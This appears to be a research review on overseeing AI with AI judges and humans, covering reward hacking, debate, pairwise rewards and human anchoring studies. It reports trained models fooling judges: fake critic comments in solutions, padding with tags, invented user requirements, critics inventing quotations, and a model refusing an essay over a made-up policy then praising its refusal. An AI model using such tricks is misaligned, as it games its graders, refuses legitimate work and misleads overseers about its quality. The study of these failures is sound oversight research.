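A model may learn to fool a weak judge even when the judge has a trusted reference answer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, which was given the correct answer to each school math problem and scored the model's solution from 1 to 5. When training was unrestrained, the scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had learned to raise its scores by adding surplus brackets and HTML tags. A drift penalty prevented the worst of this, as did the paper's own method, gradient regularization.

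### Maths solutions graded one at a time

Kenton and colleagues, whose AI judge accepted 128 in the letters problem, measured the same process with a larger model and no reference answer. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on AIME-style problems, using a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was overseeing a stronger one.

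Reward hacking here means a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when its verdicts are no better than chance. When the judge saw only the solution, this coefficient fell steadily. The reward kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked and then declined.

The model's main trick was to write comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic. About 90 per cent of its solutions contained such comments 30 per cent of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60 per cent. The solution that gave 128, for example, includes a review by an imaginary critic named Bob and reports that "Bob can't find flaws". The model also used authoritative language, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

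Persuasion also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematics did. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model directly on the true answers, its reward was much higher on the training problems than on unseen ones. This gap was far smaller when they trained against an AI judge, and the difference between the two methods was greater when they used only a fifth of the problems. Their explanation is that a judge's weakness is much the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, then use it everywhere.

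### Training a critic alongside the solver

In the debate version, one model trains as both the solver and the critic. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r, so the critic gains whenever the judge rejects the solution.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution alone | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
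| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate's peak is higher, but they say the figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

Debate kept the judge reliable for much longer and accuracy near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the two-point gain. Developers need an answer key to find the peak, and those who need an AI judge usually don't have one. Without debate, they would probably train past the peak and end up with a worse model. Debate took more steps to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver.

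In one problem, the solver had to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. It calculated that one sum had to be at least about 3.62, assumed the sum could equal that bound, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic objected that the sum could not equal the bound, because the cubic equation that should then have three positive roots has only one real root. The judge checked this and rejected the solution without needing a contrast answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, but the critic never gave that figure or any other.

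The critic also developed tricks. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, as its instructions required. Later it rarely did, because conceding lowered its reward. Some of its objections identified steps that the solver had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers, and these seldom won a majority of the judge's votes. In one case the critic alleged a contradiction in a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

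Those results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words per critique. In early runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will teach the players to hack the judge unless something restricts them. But a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They also describe a parallel experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The problems in that experiment were easier, and the starting model could already solve and judge most of them.

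A weaker judge was easier to bluff. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference. Elasky and colleagues found that replies added little, but they had not trained their critics against the judge. Replies are probably more valuable once the critic has learned to bluff.

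The critic also had to keep learning, since preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without one. An untrained critic that helps a judge on the model's current answers may therefore give little protection against a model that is learning to get past both.

### Rewarding the better of two solutions

Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise rewards, which makes their work the most direct test of whether a contrast answer helps during training. The judge compared two of the model's solutions to the same problem and picked one as better. The chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other received 0. They expected this to make the judge harder to hack, because seeing a correct solution should make it less likely to accept an incorrect one.

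The model hacked the pairwise judge faster than it hacked the judge that saw one solution. Both runs used the same total number of judgements, because the single-solution run used seven votes per solution instead of the usual eight, so extra judging doesn't explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues attribute it to pairwise rewards training a model more efficiently towards whatever the judge prefers, and the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness.

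This preliminary run held back no problems for validation, though the run it was compared with didn't either. Kenton and colleagues didn't study the solutions in detail, so they can't say which features made solutions win. The result comes from one experiment with one judge, and it deserves less confidence than the debate result.

A plausible reason for it, though, is that the judge can reward correctness only when one solution is right and the other wrong. If 73 per cent of solutions are correct, this happens in 39 per cent of pairs when the two solutions succeed or fail independently, but in only 20 per cent when their errors have a correlation of 0.5, which is quite possible for two attempts by one model. In the other 61 to 80 per cent, the judge still has to pick a winner, and if only the final answer counts, it must do so on some basis other than correctness.

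A judge that sees one solution at a time can give two correct solutions the same reward. Suppose it accepts a correct solution in 90 per cent of votes when the tone is plain and 92 per cent when the tone is confident. A confident tone then adds 0.02 to the expected reward. If the same judge has to choose between two correct solutions and picks the confident one 70 per cent of the time, the confident solution's expected reward is 0.7 and the plain one's is 0.3, a difference of 0.4. These figures are invented, but Tripathi and colleagues' judges did declare far fewer ties when they compared answers.

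### Gains from comparison in chat, code and video

Other studies report that comparison improves training. Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, on 1,000 requests from real chat users, with another copy of the model as the judge. The model wrote eight answers to each request, and the judge scored them in one of four ways. The table gives the trained models' win rates in per cent.

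| How the judge read the eight answers | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| One at a time | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Each beside one answer picked at random | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| Every possible pair | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| Every possible group of three | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Comparing every pair of answers was better than scoring answers one at a time on all three measures, although the margins of error overlap for creative writing. Comparing groups of three was better still on hard prompts, but not elsewhere. Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Aggarwal and colleagues didn't equalise the number of judgements, so some of the gain may come from the extra judging that pairs require.

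More importantly, none of these figures measures correctness. GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval and GPT-4.1 judged ArenaHard, both by comparing the model's answer with another system's. A model that learned to make its answers look better would score well on these benchmarks even if those answers contained no fewer mistakes.

*ReinDriveGen* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used comparison to train a model that generates driving videos, including rare events such as a car spinning or rolling over. The model made 16 videos of each scene, and a preference model compared the vehicles in every pair. On a fixed test set, the preference model picked the better image 95 per cent of the time, against 91 per cent for a version that scored each image separately.

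Zhang and colleagues chose comparison because they thought separate scores would be easier to hack. Many training algorithms subtract the group's average reward and divide by its standard deviation, so scores of 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.91 become −1, −1, 1 and 1, as scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 would. A trivial difference in scores can therefore affect training as much as a large one. In Zhang and colleagues' pairwise version, a video won a comparison only if the preference model was more than 85 per cent sure, so close comparisons had no winner. They also built each training pair from images of the same vehicle in the same frame, and sometimes blurred the better image and sharpened the worse one so that the preference model couldn't rely on sharpness. Kenton and colleagues' pairwise judge had neither the confidence threshold nor these controls on the training pairs.

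Zhang and colleagues trained a video model for 200 steps on five kinds of scene. Pairwise rewards led to more realistic vehicles than separate scores, which sometimes led to visible artefacts. But the evidence for this is a set of example images. The researchers tracked progress with a score from the same preference model that supplied the reward, so the score couldn't be used to tell whether the video model was exploiting that judge.

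The Nanbeige LLM Lab compared its model's answers with a fixed reference answer instead of with each other. The lab first trained the model on scores given to each answer separately, then on a reward that depended on whether each answer beat the reference (*Nanbeige 4.1-3B*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Before | After separate scores | After comparison with a reference | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
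| Arena-Hard V2 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 73.8 | AI judge |
| Multi-Challenge | 44.4 | 47.7 | 55.1 | AI judge |
| LiveCodeBench V6 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 65.6 | Running the code |

The comparison stage came second, so we can't tell from the table whether comparison is better than separate scoring or the model just benefited from more training. But the comparison stage raised both AI-judged scores by more than seven points and left the only score based on correctness almost unchanged, even though the lab had trained its pairwise reward model partly on code.

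The best evidence for comparing answers that doesn't rest on a judge's opinion comes from *You Only Judge Once* (2026), which describes a reward model that scores several answers to a question about an image in one pass. As a baseline, the paper reports four training runs with a reward model that scored one answer at a time, two of which failed. In one, the model replied to everything with exclamation marks, and in the other, the hallucination rate rose from 39.6 to 52.1 per cent. A lower learning rate and a stronger drift penalty brought that rate down to 38.5 per cent, so that second failure was partly due to the training settings.

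### Judges that reason before they score

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* suggests that the kind of judge may matter more than the grading format. Researchers at Meta and Yale treated the large model gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, trained chat models against those judges, and used the large model to score the results. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 9, and others gave only the score. The table reports agreement as Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect.

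| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold standard on fixed answers | Gold-standard score of the trained chat models |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold standard's | 0.86 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold standard's | 0.89 | Became very high |

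A judge's agreement on fixed answers barely predicted the result of training against it. The 14B judge with a rubric had the highest agreement but still led to reward hacking, while the 4B reasoning judge had one of the lowest and led to very high scores.

Those high scores, however, did not mean the responses were good. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success, one chat model refused, citing an invented policy against essays. It then added text to make the response look finished and a note praising the refusal. The gold-standard judge consistently rated such responses highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1 also preferred this model's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. The successful judges had learned from the gold standard's reasoning, so they may have inherited its weaknesses,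 in which case the same trick would work on both.

The researchers repeated the experiment with judges that compared two answers, and the pattern was the same. Training against the judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, while training against the one with reasoning led to high scores through tricks. This part of the study was small because training took about six times as long with these judges.

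One of the tricks exploited the comparison itself. The model added requirements to the user's request that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as genuine and marked the rival answer down for missing them. The model trained with the pairwise judge scored 86.2 per cent on ArenaHard's hard prompts, close to o3's 86.8, while the model trained on separate scores reached 39.1. The pairwise judge was also larger, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Still, anyone who saw only the scores would take them as strong evidence that comparison helps.

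### What could reconcile the results

How the outcome is measured explains more of the disagreement than anything else. Kenton and colleagues found that pairwise rewards train a model efficiently towards what a judge prefers. That counts as a success if the outcome is scored by another AI judge with similar preferences, but as a failure if it is scored against an answer key. The gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard are therefore compatible with the faster hacking in mathematics. Nanbeige's results also fit, since they showed large gains when AI judges scored the outputs and none when the code was run.

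The effect of the measure is hard to separate from the effect of the task, because researchers use answer keys where they exist and judges where they don't. Pairwise rewards may really suit chat better, because one of two adequate essays is usually better than the other, and a judge that compares them can reward that difference. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem are equally good if only the final answer counts. The image-question runs also show that separate scores can fail badly against an objective measure.

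Judge strength probably matters a lot, but it doesn't explain why comparison failed in one study and succeeded in another. Kenton and colleagues' judge was weaker than the model for most of the training, and Aggarwal and colleagues got their gains from a judge no stronger than the model at the start. Aggarwal and colleagues did vary the judge's strength in mathematics experiments, where the judge scored each answer separately and they measured the results against true answers. The 1.7B model's average on five competitions rose from 35.2 per cent to 38.8 with a copy of itself as judge, to 41.9 with a 32B judge, and to 43.4 when that 32B judge had first practised on the model's own answers. So grading one answer at a time can work well when the judge is much stronger than the model.

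Both studies also drew the contrast answer from the same source, comparing the model's own attempts with each other. Giving the practised 32B judge the reference answers made its verdicts about ten points more accurate on fixed solutions, but the model trained on those verdicts averaged 43.2 per cent, no better than when the judge had no reference answers.

The form of the verdict is a more promising explanation for the faster hacking. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to name a winner, even when both solutions were correct. Aggarwal and colleagues' judge read two answers together but scored each from 0 to 10, so equally good answers could earn the same reward. Zhang and colleagues ignored close comparisons. If forced choices cause the faster hacking, training against a judge that sees both solutions but can score them equally should produce much less of it. A good test would use Kenton and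 colleagues' mathematics problems, give each format the same number of judgements, and measure the results against the answer key.

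## Do people catch more errors when they see both sides

The judges in the training experiments were all AI models. A person who checks an AI's work usually reads its answer first and looks for objections afterwards, if at all. By then the answer may have influenced what the person believes and which evidence they notice. Seeing the other side could correct that, or it could make the person more suspicious of everything the AI writes, even the parts that are correct.

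### How a first answer influences later judgement

Anchoring is the influence of a starting value on a later estimate. In a 1974 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. An AI's answer is better evidence than a wheel spin, so an overseer should give it some weight. But an overseer who later finds a reason to distrust the answer may not fully discount it.

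Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence for what one already believes and to judge it more favourably. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it accounts of two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the study favouring their view at 1.5 and the other at −1.6. Opponents also preferred the study on their own side. After reading both, the two groups reported being further apart than before, so seeing both sides doesn't remove the bias by itself.

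Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked some students in 1984 to consider, at each step, whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction. This reduced the bias more than asking students to be as fair as possible. Psychologists call the strategy "consider the opposite", and its success is the main psychological argument for showing an overseer a case against the AI's answer. However, the students had to hold both studies to the same standard, which is more than just reading an opposing case.

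### Better discrimination or less trust

An overseer can catch more errors by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just by rejecting more answers. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an overseer accepts 72 of the right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, for 78 correct verdicts. After reading the other side each time, the overseer accepts only 8 of the wrong answers. If the overseer has become better at telling right from wrong, they might still accept 72 of the right answers, for 84 correct verdicts. If they have only become more suspicious, they would accept about 55 of the right answers under the noise model, for 67 correct verdicts.

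The d′ of the noise model separates these two cases. For an overseer who accepts or rejects answers,

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z is the inverse of Φ. In the example, d′ is 0.76 before the overseer reads the other side. It stays at 0.76 if only trust falls, and doubles to 1.53 if discrimination improves.

### Hard questions and an AI that is usually right

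Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online to answer four hard two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose each person's questions so that the AI got exactly three right when asked directly. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

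Participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was correct. Half then read two AI-written arguments, one for each answer. Everyone questioned a chatbot freely before giving a final probability. Participants typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

| | Conversation only | Both arguments, then conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the AI's answer, in log-odds | 1.60 | 1.07 |
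| Final accuracy | 69% | 73% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.329 | 0.376 |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Someone who starts at 50 per cent ends up 83 per cent sure that the AI is right after a shift of 1.60, and 74 per cent sure after a shift of 1.07. The arguments therefore weakened the AI's influence considerably. They had no significant effect on overall accuracy, and someone who accepted every answer the AI gave would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

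In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, and found no matching loss on the questions it got right. The AI got a quarter of the questions wrong, so if there really was no loss on the rest, the four-point overall difference in accuracy implies a gain of about 16 points on that quarter.

That looks like better discrimination, but another result counts against it. Recchia and colleagues predicted that reading both arguments would widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and towards wrong ones. They found no significant evidence of this.

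A general loss of trust could also explain the gain, because the researchers counted an answer as chosen whenever someone gave it a probability above 50 per cent. Someone who saw only the conversation might be 90 per cent sure of a right answer from the AI and 55 per cent sure of a wrong one. Lowering the log-odds of both by 0.53, the average difference between the groups, gives 84 and 42 per cent. This person would now reject the wrong answer and still accept the right one, although trust in both fell equally in log-odds.

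Brier scores were significantly worse for people who had read both arguments. Recchia and colleagues point out that the other participants deferred more confidently to an AI that was usually right, but this can't fully explain the difference. Someone who always gave the AI's answer 83 per cent would average 0.194, while always giving it 74 per cent would average a slightly better 0.188, so a modest drop in confidence shouldn't worsen the score by itself. Perhaps confidence fell unevenly, or one of the arguments left some people confidently wrong.

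Across both groups, participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of these 72, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. In 40 of the 72, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

### Checking facts with ChatGPT

An older experiment reports the full breakdown by right and wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to check. The AI was the summer 2023 version of ChatGPT, which worked from ten relevant Wikipedia passages and reached the right verdict on 78 per cent of claims. Some participants saw its explanation of that verdict. Others saw two explanations side by side, one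 arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false.

The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. The d′ values follow from those percentages when a judgement that matched ChatGPT's verdict counts as accepting it, even if the person had not seen it.

| What people saw besides the claim | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61 | 49 | 0.25 |
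| One explanation | 87 | 35 | 0.74 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79 | 54 | 0.91 |
| Wikipedia passages and one explanation | 87 | 43 | 0.95 |

Explanations for both sides raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when it was right. People's ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed, so most of the benefit came from people trusting ChatGPT less. With the Wikipedia passages, people caught almost as many errors and lost less accuracy when ChatGPT was right, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1.0 for one explanation. Small differences in d′ mean little with only 16 people in each group and about four wrong verdicts per person.

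The participants' comments help explain why the second explanation added so little. They most often said they had chosen whichever side seemed more convincing, and ChatGPT could write a convincing case for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The explanation in favour repeated the false ranking as if Wikipedia supported it, while the explanation against correctly put Torre fifth, so a reader who couldn't check had only two conflicting assertions to go on.

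In about 27 per cent of the comments, people said that both explanations reached the same conclusion. ChatGPT's explanations sometimes supported the claim that Si and colleagues had told it to dispute, which was a useful clue that there was no good case against the claim. Explanations from a model with more training in persuasion would probably not contain that clue.

### When both sides help overall

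Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, g the gain in the overseer's accuracy when the AI is wrong, and l the loss when it is right. Seeing both sides changes overall accuracy by

(1 − a)·g − a·l,

which is positive only if a < g / (g + l).

In Si and colleagues' experiment, the second explanation raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right, so the break-even point was 21 / (21 + 14), or 60 per cent. ChatGPT's accuracy was well above that, at 78 per cent, and the second explanation lowered people's overall accuracy by about six points. For Recchia and colleagues' experiment, a loss of zero would mean that showing both arguments helps however accurate the AI is, but a small error in the estimated loss would change that conclusion. If the true loss were two points,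 the same four-point overall improvement would imply a gain of 22 points when the AI was wrong and a break-even point of 92 per cent.

Average accuracy is a poor goal for oversight, however, since approving everything can score well. Accepting all of ChatGPT's verdicts would have scored 78 per cent, more than people did with either one explanation or the passages. If d′ is 0.75 and the AI is right 78 per cent of the time, even the threshold that maximises average accuracy only raises it to 78.6 per cent, by accepting 98 per cent of right answers and catching 9 per cent of wrong ones.

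An overseer usually has a reason to care more about one kind of mistake. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does c times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Seeing both sides then reduces total harm if

c > a·l / ((1 − a)·g).

With Si and colleagues' figures, c has to be above 2.4. Medical advice seems to meet this condition easily, since rejecting a right answer may only lead to a second check, while accepting a wrong one may injure someone. If the AI's accuracy rose to 95 per cent and g and l stayed the same, c would have to be above about 13. So suspicion becomes harder to justify as models improve, unless the remaining errors are more harmful or the overseer gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

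### Debates with human judges

Two newer experiments tested whether debate helps people tell true claims from false ones. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged factual claims about the disease after three rounds of exchanges, in which they could ask questions, with either two AI debaters or one AI consultant. The researchers assigned the consultant's side at random, so the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

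People's accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate but fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Combining the published subgroups shows that people were right about 84 per cent of the time when the consultant was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. A consultant that was right about 70 per cent of the time would therefore have matched debate, assuming people trusted it as much as they trusted the actual one.

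Unlike the second explanation in Si and colleagues' experiment, debate seems to have improved discrimination. The consultancy figures imply a d′ of about 0.67. If the adviser is right half the time, a person with that d′ can reach an accuracy of at most 63 per cent, even with the ideal level of distrust. Accuracy with debate was seven points above that limit, probably because the second debater provided sources as well as an opinion, and people could question both debaters on the points in dispute.

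Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views. They changed a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions with consultancy, compared with 8.6 per cent with debate. Among sceptics, debate's advantage of about five points could have been due to chance. Debate also gave better Brier scores (0.231 against 0.335), whereas Recchia and colleagues had found that it gave worse ones. That difference makes sense, because confidently deferring to an adviser worsens Brier scores only a little when the adviser is right three quarters of the time, but a lot when it is right half the time.

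Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had paid for research into them and then given up. Each participant judged a single question before and after either reading a debate or talking to a consultant. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

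| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |

The 16-point improvement with debate was statistically significant, but it overstates the benefit. The debate group happened to start well below chance, which left more room to improve. It finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group, a gap that could be random variation in groups of this size. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, and their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points. Across all 324 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 per cent, and this 11-point gain is probably a fairer estimate of the benefit.

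About a fifth of each group moved from a wrong answer to a right one, so debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes. Debate seems to have helped because few people in the debate group abandoned a right answer, as in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

Less trust would explain why people in the debate group changed their minds less often, but not why 19 of their 23 changes were towards the truth. If they had changed their minds regardless of the truth, only 13 or 14 of the changes would have been towards it, given how many people started out wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 of the 34 changes were towards the truth, which is about what we would expect if people followed an adviser that is right half the time. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, while accuracy fell slightly.

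Carro and colleagues also put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority vote. The majority was right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Discussing the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it. No subject expert had checked the statements people judged, so the answer key could contain errors.

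Neither experiment compared debate with open consultancy, where the AI defends the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published oversight method that had outperformed open consultancy with a modern AI and human judges.

### Conflicting answers without an argument

An overseer may also see several answers without anyone arguing about them. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each person read one, two or three AI-written passages. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which is correct, or Germany. The researchers edited the passages to give matching details about whichever country they named.

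When people saw one passage, or several that agreed, those who had started with a different answer switched to the AI's in 36 of 38 cases when it was right and 18 of 19 when it was wrong. When three passages disagreed, 71 per cent of those who had started with a different answer switched to the majority answer when it was right, and 69 per cent when it was wrong. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging when they should. They had little basis for judging because the passages were equally detailed and nobody could look anything up.

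Disagreement between passages seemed to make people read more carefully. Lee and colleagues found that people who saw conflicting passages answered more comprehension questions correctly, after adjusting for how many passages were correct. The effect was clear with two passages but not with three, where some people went with the majority. An overseer who reads more carefully and can also check the facts might be better at telling correct passages from incorrect ones.

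A contrastive explanation can also address the mistake a person is likely to make. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), 628 people chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI suggested pilates. An ordinary explanation listed its advantages, while the contrastive one included the prediction that many people would choose resistance training and the reason pilates was better for flexibility.

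Once the AI's help was gone, people who had seen the contrastive explanations got 47 per cent of cases right, compared with 39 per cent for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32 per cent for people who had never had the AI's help. But while they had the help, they were no more accurate than people with ordinary explanations, and they followed the AI's wrong suggestions just as often, 58 per cent of the time.

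This was close to inevitable, because whenever the AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was also wrong, though a less common mistake. The explanation still argued for the AI's choice. Buçinca and colleagues note that earlier studies found that seeing a second opinion reduced overreliance in some situations. They suggest that their own contrasts didn't reduce it because the alternative was never the better option. The experiment shows that a contrast can teach people about a task, but it couldn't test whether a contrast with the correct answer helps them catch errors.

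### Explanations that people can check

The clearest improvement in telling right suggestions from wrong ones came in a study that didn't show people a second answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI suggested the right answer to six of the questions. The table shows, as percentages, how often people agreed with a right suggestion and how often they found the right answer despite a wrong one.

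| Shown with the AI's suggestion | Agreed when it was right | Found the answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 |
| The AI's probability for every option | 55.0 | 35.0 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 |
| An AI-written explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 |

Showing people probabilities for all the options reminds them that other answers are possible, without arguing for any of them. It lowered agreement with right suggestions as much as it raised recovery from wrong ones, as a loss of trust would, although with 20 people in each group, differences this small could be chance. The AI-written explanation raised both agreement with right suggestions and recovery from wrong ones by about 20 points or more, which a change in trust alone can't do.

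The result didn't carry over to visual puzzles, where people had to find the missing panel in a pattern. People who saw an AI-written explanation recovered from 16.2 per cent of wrong suggestions, compared with 37.5 per cent for people who saw probabilities, though the differences between formats weren't statistically significant. Perhaps readers can follow a written argument about a logic question step by step and notice where it fails, but find it harder to compare a description of shapes with the picture. If so, an overseer gains more from a case that is easy to check than from a second case that is hard to check.

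### Checking before seeing the AI's answer

Another way to avoid anchoring overseers is to withhold the AI's answer at first. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions of the same kind as before. The freelancers gave an initial view, read the AI's answer and then did about 20 minutes of online research on each question. Their research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They think finding support for some of the AI's claims made people more confident in its conclusion. Online sources may also have been most misleading on the questions the AI got wrong.

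Asking people for their own view first was evidently not enough to protect them. Buçinca and colleagues found the same. When they showed the contrastive explanation only after people had chosen an exercise, people still followed wrong suggestions 59 per cent of the time. In that version the explanation gave reasons against the person's own choice, which may have made it more persuasive.

Ten other freelancers did the same research without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73 per cent, almost exactly the same as those who had seen them, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the answers, and two scored 50 and 58 per cent, lower than nearly all of the 106. Most people who had seen the answers scored close to the AI's own accuracy of 75 per cent, as one would expect if they largely deferred to it. Ten people are too few for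 firm conclusions, but people who haven't seen the AI's answers probably repeat fewer of its mistakes, which makes their disagreements with it more informative.
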